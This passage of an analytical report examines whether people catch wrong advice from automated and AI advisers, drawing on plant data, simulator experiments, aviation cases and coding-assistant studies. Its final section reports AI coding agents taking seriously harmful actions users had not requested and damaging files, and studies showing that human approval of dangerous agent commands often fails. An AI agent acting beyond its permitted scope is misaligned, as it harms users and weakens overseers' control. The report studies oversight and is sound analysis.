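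Gu and colleagues, who all work for Liveline, conclude that software needs operators' acceptance as well as good performance. That is plausible, but the 23 per cent figure is weak evidence for it. They don't report how many policies operators overrode with the term in place. The figure also can't be a simple share of the 15 policies they say they evaluated, because 23 per cent of 15 is about three and a half. It comes from the company's internal dashboards, which nobody outside the company has audited.

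The trust term could also make mistakes harder to notice. It selects for settings close to past practice, which are less likely to be disastrous. But this removes the recommendations an operator would most readily question and leaves errors that look like ordinary settings. A higher acceptance rate would then be partly due to the software's design, even if operators checked no more carefully than before.

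Better evidence of influence comes from cases where operators followed advice that differed from their usual practice. JPT's *Field Deployments of AI-Based IOCaaS Advancing Artificial Lift and Flow Assurance* describes one at a ConocoPhillips gas field in British Columbia. During a cold spell, the software recommended injecting methanol at two points to prevent ice-like plugs. Field operators said they wouldn't necessarily have treated those points so early, because there were no obvious signs of trouble. This is a single event described by the software's supplier, OPX Ai, and nobody can know whether plugs would have formed without the methanol.

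At a Chevron gas field in Alberta, the same supplier's software at first only gave advice, and engineers had to approve every action it recommended. Within the year of deployment, Chevron let it adjust some valve setpoints and restart compressors without approval. JPT says this changed because the models had proved accurate, but it doesn't report how many recommendations the engineers had approved or rejected.

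### Systems that operators stop using

Refineries have used real-time optimisation software for decades to calculate the most profitable settings from a mathematical model of the plant. Umesh Mathur, an engineer interviewed in Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*, says that open-loop applications, which only give advice, "hardly ever provide sustained economic benefits".

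Mathur gives no data for this and doesn't say why the benefits fade. Operators may stop entering the recommended settings, or enter them after conditions have changed. Engineers may also stop maintaining the model, so that following its advice no longer helps. Only the first explanation implies that operators seldom accept the advice. His remark is therefore a reason to doubt that advice usually works well, but it doesn't show that operators reject it.

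There is more evidence about advanced process control, which acts by itself instead of giving advice. Operators can still clearly reject its actions by switching it off. In *Switching off*, Boder draws on a long career as a control engineer to explain why they do it. The model may have drifted away from the real process, or the engineers may have left out a limit that operators care about. Operators may also switch off software that works well, some because they were off shift during the training and others because they prefer to run the unit themselves.

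Operators can also stop a controller from doing much without switching it off. Boder was once called to a refinery where a large optimisation system had been off for some time. He found that operators had gradually tightened the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the software had almost nothing left to adjust. Suppose a controller may set a temperature between 140 and 160 °C, and an operator narrows the range to 149–151 °C. The controller is still running, but the operator has more or less chosen the temperature. A log that counts only rejected recommendations would not show this.

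Tight limits also restrict the damage that faulty software can do, which is part of the case for limited automatic control. But engineers choose the limits for that kind of control after studying the hazards, whereas operators may narrow a controller's limits out of habit and never widen them again. Boder says a few sites prevent this by locking some of the limits, so an operator who dislikes the controller has to switch it off and the engineers find out.

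Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, which appears to date from the 2000s, reports that advanced controllers were running 86 per cent of the time on average in a Shell survey and 77 per cent in a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. Those figures would mean the controllers were off for about 51 and 84 days a year. Mathur says that closed-loop optimisers typically stay online at least 99 per cent of the time, which would mean less than four days off a year, but he is talking about successful projects.

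These percentages don't measure how often operators reject the software. They would overstate rejection when a controller is off because an instrument has failed, and understate it when a controller is on but its limits are so tight that it does almost nothing.

Oil & Gas Journal also reports that 25 per cent of advanced control applications fail within months of startup, and another 40 per cent within about three years. It links the later failures to poor support and a lack of monitoring. The article doesn't explain where these figures come from, and it introduces a second article about software for maintaining such controllers. Emerson, which sells control systems, says that companies have turned off "a significant proportion" of these applications within a few years. One cause it gives is faulty valves, which have little to do with trust.

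*Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations*, a 2013 conference abstract, adds that operators sometimes return to old habits within months of the supplier leaving. They may also disable a controller after an incident it didn't cause. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* also describes operators who distrust the software, and says that a lack of systems for tracking its performance makes the distrust worse. This lack of tracking may be one reason so few plants publish useful figures.

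Surveys can also make acceptance look more common than it is if they miss plants that have abandoned their AI advisers. Suppose ten plants install AI advisers. Operators follow 95 per cent of the advice at four plants and 40 per cent at the other six, for an average of 62 per cent. If the six plants then stop using their advisers, a survey a few years later will find only plants with 95 per cent acceptance. Operators at those plants really would accept nearly all the advice, but their acceptance rate would be weak evidence of how operators respond when AI advice is first introduced.

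### The published figures

The figures below measure different things, so it would make no sense to average them.

| Site | Advice or control | Result | Share of what, and period | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima County wastewater plant | Recommended chlorine doses | Followed nearly 100% of the time | Recommended doses | Two Jacobs engineers |
| JFE blast furnace, combined guidance | Advice to add or cut coal | "Mostly followed" | Recommended changes over 12 days, no percentage | Hashimoto and colleagues, who developed it |
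| JFE blast furnace, semiautomatic trial | Coal changes awaiting approval | All accepted | Proposed changes, except at extreme temperatures or during long spells of poor gas flow | JFE researchers who developed it |
| TotalEnergies refinery, Port Arthur | Steam-pressure alerts | At least two acted on | No total given, since the model's introduction | TotalEnergies, in Control Global |
| Car-parts factory using Liveline | Automatic control policies | 23% overridden | 15 policies according to the paper, over six months | **Supplier:** Gu and colleagues |
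| Sites in a Shell survey | Automatic advanced control | Running 86% of the time | Controller time, period not given | Shell, in Oil & Gas Journal |
| Ethylene plants | Automatic advanced control | Running 77% of the time | Controller time, period not given | Solomon, in Oil & Gas Journal |
| Process plants generally | Automatic advanced control | 25% fail within months, another 40% within about three years | Applications installed | Oil & Gas Journal, basis not given |
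| Refineries and petrochemical plants | Closed-loop optimisation | Online 99% of the time or more | Time at successful projects, period not given | Mathur, in Control Global, no data given |

Only the three results from Pima County and JFE describe operators' overall response to specific recommendations, and all three point to high acceptance. They show that routine acceptance could become a problem at real plants, but they are far too few to show that it is typical. The table has no figures for drinking-water works, power grids or cement plants, though some may exist.

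None of these sources gives a wrong-acceptance rate for plant operators. JFE had much of the data needed to estimate one, since it recorded each recommendation, whether operators acted within an hour, and the temperature ten hours later. The researchers also had a rule for identifying operators' mistakes, which they used to clean the network's training data. They could have used a similar rule to identify wrong recommendations and counted how many operators carried out, but they reported only the average effect on temperature.

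## Whether people catch wrong advice in process control and aviation

Simulator experiments can work like seeded tests. Researchers give people some wrong advice, make sure they have the evidence to see that it is wrong, and count how many follow it anyway.

### A life-support system with a fallible adviser

Psychologists in Berlin have run several such tests with AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system automatically controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, much as control loops do in a plant. The operator steps in when something breaks.

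*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) begins with an experiment on 56 engineering students. In a 4.5-hour session, the students learned to recognise nine faults, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, and all passed a test. During the experiment, an alarm announced each fault, and the student had to identify the cause and order the matching repair. For 42 of the students, an aid displayed a diagnosis, while the other 14 worked without it.

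The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to confirm most diagnoses. For the hardest faults, the students also had to operate part of the system and watch how it responded. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. The researchers told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

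The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours. Its 19th diagnosis was wrong, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't especially hard to recognise.

Other AutoCAMS experiments have produced very different rates. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a 2008 experiment in which 23 engineering students used an aid that failed to announce two of the 14 faults and, shortly afterwards, gave its one wrong diagnosis. Most of the students still followed that diagnosis.

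| Experiment | What the aid did before its wrong diagnosis | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 11 correct diagnoses, two missed faults | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 correct diagnoses | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, students who had not seen the aid fail | 5 or 20 correct diagnoses | 9 of 44 (20%) |

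Another 2008 study, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, found a rate of 21 per cent, according to Manzey and colleagues. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 20 and 74 per cent. Students in the 74 per cent group opened only about 60 per cent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, whereas those in the 20 per cent group opened 92 per cent of the necessary ones. The two measures aren't identical, but they suggest that the groups' checking habits differed a lot even though their tasks were almost the same. A plant therefore can't assume that its own wrong-acceptance rate will match an experiment's, even if the experiment resembles its control room.

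The aid was still useful. Students working alone got about 9 per cent of their first diagnoses wrong, while those with an aid got almost none wrong when the aid was right. Over the 19 faults in the first experiment, that makes roughly 1.7 errors per student without an aid and 0.4 per student with one. If people follow 43 per cent of wrong diagnoses and make no other mistakes, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before they did as badly as people without one. A plant could therefore have good reason to keep an adviser even if its operators catch only half of the adviser's errors, but it shouldn't count those operators as a strong safeguard.

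Manzey and colleagues also varied how much the aid did after making a diagnosis:

- One version left the student to work out and carry out the response, and 6 of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis.
- A second listed the necessary actions for the student to carry out by hand, and 7 of 14 followed it.
- A third carried out the whole response once the student approved it, and 5 of 14 followed it.

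The second version was advisory-only, while the third acted on the user's approval. Carrying out the actions by hand gave no detectable protection against a wrong diagnosis. With only 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it found no evidence that typing in a recommendation makes people think harder about whether it is right.

Some evidence suggests that people check more when software will act without them. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which used a similar simulation, one aid carried out its plan unless the person vetoed it. People using that aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions. Manzey and colleagues caution that the veto gave people a fixed interval in which to check, so the extra checking may have come from the timing.

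### Looking without noticing

In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, about four in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so without checking all the relevant readings. They had also checked less from the start, opening 49 per cent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 89 per cent for the students who later caught the error.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Those readings unambiguously contradicted the aid.

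Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it went through the contradictory readings at the same pace as when the aid had been right.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them hadn't opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fit the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who caught the error, all but four could recall the readings.

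Checking is therefore hard to verify. A plant that logged which trends and instruments its operators opened would have recorded 11 of the 18 students in the first experiment as careful. The plant would learn more by looking at whether operators slow down when an instrument disagrees with the recommendation. An operator who spends three seconds on the turbidity trend whether or not it fits the proposed dose probably isn't comparing the two.

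The students differed from plant operators in ways that could push the rate in either direction. They had only a few hours of training, and nothing real depended on their decisions. An operator with ten years at a plant should recognise an implausible diagnosis more easily. But the researchers had just warned the students about errors, and the readings were always conclusive. Operators may receive months of good advice without such a reminder, and their instruments can be ambiguous or broken. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to any particular plant. The finding that people can look at contrary evidence without taking it in is more likely to apply to operators, because the students knew what the readings meant, so ignorance of the system doesn't explain it.

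### Why checking weakens

People miss wrong advice partly because they are busy with other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in both novices and experts. An operator who has a recommendation to check and a pump to restart will naturally spend his time on the pump, because nobody else is dealing with it, while the software seems to be handling the dose.

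This is often a sensible way to divide one's attention. Students in the first AutoCAMS experiment learned to check efficiently. As the experiment went on, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening more than 90 per cent of the essential ones. But the same process can continue until checking becomes a habit that no longer involves any comparison.

Good experience with an adviser also makes people less suspicious of it. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which correct advice raises trust, higher trust leads to less checking, and less checking does no harm as long as the advice stays correct. Failures lower trust much more than correct advice raises it. In their second experiment, trust rose as the aid kept getting diagnoses right, but students who saw it fail at the beginning still trusted it less than the others did after 15 correct diagnoses.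 Those students were also much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later, and some training programmes try to reproduce this benefit.

The same experiment didn't confirm that longer good experience leads to more errors. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only 3 of 22 after 20. The difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Sessions lasted at most two hours, so the experiment can't rule out an effect that takes months to develop. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites some support for such an effect, a review which found that people made more errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

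People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, as laboratory searches of simulated baggage scans have shown. If plant operators do the same, improving a model from 95 to 99.9 per cent accuracy would greatly reduce the number of wrong recommendations, but operators would miss a larger share of those that remained.

Operators may miss wrong advice even when they are paying attention. Suppose an operator checks each recommended coagulant dose with a quick test. The test flags every wrong dose, but it also mistakenly flags one sound dose in 100.

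| | Software wrong 5% of the time | Software wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations in 10,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Sound recommendations that the test contradicts | 95 | about 100 |
| Chance that the software is wrong when the test contradicts it | 84% | 9% |

With the better software, an operator would usually be right to blame the test when it conflicts with the software, but if he did so every time, he would carry out all ten wrong doses. The rarer the software's errors, the more likely a reasonable operator is to dismiss evidence of a real one. To avoid this, he needs a second check to run whenever the first disagrees with the software. The AutoCAMS students didn't face this problem because their readings were never misleading.

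### Simulated control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tested wrong advice in a setting closer to a real plant. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the agency by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes an experiment with 31 people who had no experience of running a reactor. The researchers asked each participant to work through two simulated emergency scenarios of 45 steps each. At most steps, the automation assessed the state of the plant, for example by stating that a valve was shut, and the participant had to approve or reject the assessment. At some others, it proposed a rate for changing the reactor's power. The automation gave wrong advice at six steps in each scenario. The researchers had told the participants that it was highly reliable but sometimes wrong.

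The accuracy figures reported by Watkins and colleagues can be used to set an upper limit on how much wrong advice people followed. Their score for dependence on the automation isn't an acceptance rate, because it gives participants credit for rejecting wrong advice. For two of the four types of task, it is the same as accuracy. One type of task was to check the state of a valve or instrument. Each scenario had 17 of these steps, two of them with wrong advice. In the easier scenario, participants were 95.7 per cent accurate, making an average of 0.72 mistakes. Even if every mistake came from following wrong advice, they followed at most 36 per cent of it (0.72 of two recommendations). In the harder scenario, where the automation gave less help in finding the right instrument, the limit is 59 per cent.

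The power-change steps give lower limits, of 16 and 38 per cent. Participants only had to check whether the proposed rate was above 50 megawatts a minute, the safe limit for the experiment. Advice that breaks a simple numerical rule is easy to catch, but software can apply such a rule too, and it doesn't get tired. People are more useful for catching errors that nobody has written a rule for, but those are harder for them to find.

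While working through the steps, participants in the experiment also had to watch 12 gauges and respond whenever one fell below 20 per cent. They caught only 58 per cent of these drops. Licensed reactor operators would presumably do better, since they train for years and work in crews, but they also have far more than 12 gauges to watch.

Not everyone in these simulations over-trusted the automation. In a companion experiment with the same simulator, participants gave the automation low trust ratings although it was highly reliable, and their attitudes varied widely. Watkins and colleagues suggest that some operators may trust such systems too little and intervene unnecessarily.

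Two studies used a simulated formaldehyde plant to test AI recommendations for chemical operators. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues gave some of their 47 participants an AI system that detected abnormal conditions and recommended specific steps, with values suited to the situation. They report that the system helped people make decisions, reduced their perceived workload and improved their awareness of what was happening in the plant.

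Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 volunteers into four groups with different combinations of alarms and instructions. Some had paper procedures, some had procedures on a screen, and some had AI support as well. Each group dealt with three safety-related events. Participants with paper procedures and alarms ranked by priority rated the support from their procedures slightly higher than the other groups did, including those with AI support.

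Both studies compare people with different kinds of support, so they are evidence of how much AI recommendations help overall. They don't provide the rate at which people accept wrong recommendations, so a plant would still need to measure that itself.

### Pilots and wrong advice

Some aviation research tested professionals. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots received a false automated message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine instruments showed nothing unusual. The pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, many remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared, much as the AutoCAMS students remembered a normal nitrogen flow. More experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation did not report.

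An engine-fire warning is an unusual kind of advice, though, because ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft, while shutting down one healthy engine on an airliner is usually survivable. Pilots therefore have good reason to act even on a warning that is probably false. An operator advised to change a chemical dose slightly doesn't have that reason, and usually has more time to check.

The following year, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that half of them flew with an automated aid and had a much lower response rate than those who relied on flight instruments alone. The aided volunteers did worse because they stopped looking for problems that the instruments would have shown them. This is a reason for concern about operators who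 use AI summaries in place of the readings. However, the students had little flying knowledge, so the result is a poor guide to the size of the effect among experienced staff.

An experiment on aircraft icing comes closer to a plant's choice of what its adviser should display. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane call for different responses. In the 2001 experiment, which Manzey and colleagues describe, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids. One identified where the ice was, while the other also recommended a response. Both improved pilots' decisions when the aid was right. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something didn't fit. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response.

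That seems to conflict with the first AutoCAMS experiment, where adding recommended actions to a diagnosis made no clear difference. The recommended actions may have added little because the diagnosis already largely determined which repair the student should order. A plant diagnosis often leaves more to decide. An operator who learns that a heat exchanger is restricted could clean it, reduce the feed or wait for the next shutdown. The icing result is probably the better guide there, and an adviser that gives only a diagnosis should leave the operator more chances to notice a mistake.

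### Advice that pilots must follow

Aviation also has advice that pilots are expected to obey. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks the signals of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft get dangerously close, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, known as a resolution advisory. When both aircraft have TCAS, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Pilots normally carry out the instruction by hand, but they have to follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

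A rule like this makes sense because the pilots may have less than half a minute to respond and often can't see the other aircraft. Even if they can, they may misjudge its height and path. Coordination also works only if both crews comply, so a pilot who overrules a correct advisory can cause a collision.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb to the Russian crew and a command to descend to the cargo crew. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

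The Russian crew followed a person's instruction over a machine's, as supporters of human judgement might recommend in other circumstances. But the controller was handling two workstations alone while maintenance had made some of his usual equipment unavailable, and he didn't know what advisories TCAS had given the crews. The rules at the time were also unclear about which instruction took priority. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the TCAS advisory even if a controller has told them to do something else.

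Even so, pilots don't always comply. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared advisories with radar tracks around Boston and found that many pilots responded more slowly or gently than TCAS is designed for. Some moved in the direction opposite to the advisory. Pilots who can see the other aircraft may decide, sometimes correctly, that the advisory is unnecessary.

Überlingen is a strong argument against judging operators by how often they overrule their software, because overruling sound advice can kill people. But it doesn't show that plants should order operators to obey an AI adviser. TCAS deals with one narrowly defined danger, and engineers have tested its logic against very large numbers of simulated encounters. An AI copilot that explains alarms and suggests settings across a refinery has a much broader job and no comparable record. If a plant's advice were reliable enough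 to be mandatory and too urgent to check, the operator would no longer be a safeguard against its errors, and the plant would need other protection.

### Cadets who kept their own answers

The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues seems to show that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

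Kahn and colleagues analysed the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. The researchers classify 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's as rejections of correct advice, which they call algorithm aversion.

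The last two figures are probably much too high. The study counts people as following advice only if they change their answer. The cadets completed about 1,180 easier trials, roughly 520 of them with AI advice. The percentages are out of 516, so they appear to include trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI confirm it and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

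This could account for most of the supposed rejections. The AI was right in about 258 of the 516 trials, and cadets kept their own answer in 229 of those. They had been right 77 per cent of the time during practice. Even if time pressure reduced that to 60 per cent, the cadet and the AI would have agreed on the right answer in about 155 of the 229. The study is therefore weak evidence that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, though some of the remaining cases may well be real rejections.

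Its figures on wrong advice are more useful. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The lowest rate in the AutoCAMS table is more than twice the cadets' rate but close to the public's. Both figures, like the pathologists' negative consultations, leave out people who were already wrong when the AI agreed with them. Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an operator usually sees the recommended dose before choosing his own.

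Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower rate. The cadets may also simply have been better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, about what they would have got by guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five practice questions are a rough measure of ability. The comparison suggests only that people who can do a task themselves are harder to mislead.

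### Experts doing their own jobs

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reach a similar conclusion from research on AI that helps people interpret data. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Of the studies that found it, five recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise, but on tasks unlike their normal work. In three others, experts did realistic tasks, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. These groups add up to ten studies, not nine, so Ziadeh and Knoche seem to have counted one inconsistently. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that suited their jobs.

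Ziadeh and Knoche think that much of the automation bias found in research may come from participants who had no reason to check the advice. That is a fair criticism of experiments that pay people by the task, and perhaps of the student experiments, because Bahner and colleagues paid each student €40 and Manzey and colleagues paid €70, whether or not the student caught the error. If Ziadeh and Knoche are right, plant operators should do better than the students did, because operators know their process and are affected by the result.

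But expertise doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts doing a familiar job, and the same is more or less true of the pathologists who abandoned correct estimates on an AI's advice. The survey also covers only a handful of studies with experts, mostly in fields such as medicine, where each case is new and may hold the expert's interest. An operator who receives eight dose recommendations a day, nearly all of them sound, has less to keep him alert.

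A plant that runs seeded tests on its operators should therefore wait until they have worked with the adviser for several months, when its good record may have made them less vigilant.

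## Whether developers catch errors by coding assistants

Many software developers approve AI actions every day at work, often far more of them than an operator at a plant like Wilmington's does. Studying these developers can therefore show how professionals treat AI requests that have become routine, which short simulator experiments can't. A coding assistant writes code and runs commands on the developer's computer, for example to install a program or delete a file.

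Developers can catch a coding assistant's errors by refusing a command before it runs, or by finding a mistake in the finished code before merging it into the shared codebase. Approving a command is like accepting a recommended setpoint, since it takes a few seconds and has an immediate effect. Reviewing finished code is slower, like a plant's change-management process.

### Approving a command before it runs

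Users of the coding assistant Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Both figures are overall acceptance rates, which do not measure how many dangerous commands users stop.

The 97 per cent figure also excludes commands that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the assistant to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

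When Claude proposes a plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans, and it may be partly right. A plan explains what the assistant intends to do, whereas most permission prompts show only a raw command on a single line, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out. But developers may also reject a sound plan because they would rather do the work another way, so the rejection rate does not show that they catch errors.

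Anthropic in effect ran a large seeded test of whether people stop dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked the command, a wrong-acceptance rate of 86 per cent, which is higher than in any of the AutoCAMS experiments. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

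Anthropic also reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other numbers follow from the totals:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers would have added very little protection beyond the check. They caught 15 per cent of the commands that the check also caught, but only six of the 116 it missed (5 per cent). If testers and the check had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. A plant that relies on operators to catch whatever its automatic limits let through could have the same problem.

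Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers, since each saw only one dangerous command and the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had reached 50 prompts, or whether it chose at random when each tester saw the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the later group may have a larger share of people who click through prompts quickly.

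There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where a destructive command couldn't damage anything they owned. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what, so they may have concentrated on the programming. Developers would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent of such commands on their own computers, but the study didn't measure how many more.

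Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the results also can't show whether a seventh of the testers are reliably careful or all of them are careful a seventh of the time. A plant would want to know this about its operators, because it could learn from a reliably careful group or give that group the riskiest decisions.

People also approved many dangerous actions in smaller independent studies. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original restrictions and a record of the assistant's earlier steps approved between 24 and 33 per cent, depending on the layout.

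These volunteers had no other task, and every second request was unsafe, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a developer in the middle of a project. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of AI actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the AI should have done.

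In real work, users may let an AI agent act without review more often than they review its actions and miss an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the 80, the approval prompt gave users too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Because the paper covers only reports of damage, it can't show how often users prevented it.

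Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task, and because an AI model graded the harm.

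Since 14 August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions. But Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. Anthropic wrote in its earlier post that the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

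The finding is consistent with the recommendation because the study compared the check with people who mostly weren't careful, while the recommendation assumes a careful person. But the tester study gives little reason to expect people to be careful by default, and a plant's process is closer to production infrastructure than to a developer's private copy of code.

### Reviewing finished code

Developers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can read before somebody merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

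| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's total output grew faster than output per developer, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without writing anything. Each reviewer had twice as much to read, so it is hard to believe that they all read it as closely. Silent approval doesn't prove that a reviewer read nothing, though, since good code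 may need no comment.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. It would be easy to conclude that thinner review did no harm. But a revert happens only after somebody has noticed an error, so the revert rate depends on three things:

*revert rate = share of merged changes with an error × share of those errors that somebody notices × share of noticed errors that developers fix by reverting*

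Suppose 4 per cent of merged changes contain a serious error, people notice half of these errors, and developers revert half of the ones they notice. The revert rate is then 1 per cent. If errors double to 8 per cent but people notice only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1 per cent, but unnoticed errors have risen from two to six per 100 changes. This could easily happen at a company where fewer people read the code.

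When the number of pull requests is rising quickly, the share that are reverts understates how often changes are undone, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. Even if the error rate stays constant, three times as many changes contain three times as many errors.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix AI-authored code more often. In the week after an AI-authored pull request merged, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other pull requests. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, apparently because these developers were just busier.

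He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out hidden harm. The flat rates could also mean that the AI's code improved or that automated review caught the errors people used to catch.

Two studies of public code show how much the choice of measure matters. Both use a large collection of pull requests by AI agents from late 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted reverts within 90 days. OpenAI's Codex had a rate of 6.1 per cent, the lowest of the five agents, compared with 11.5 per cent for people. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that 5.5 per cent of Codex's merged pull requests were followed within 30 days by another pull request that fixed the original change, the highest rate of the five.

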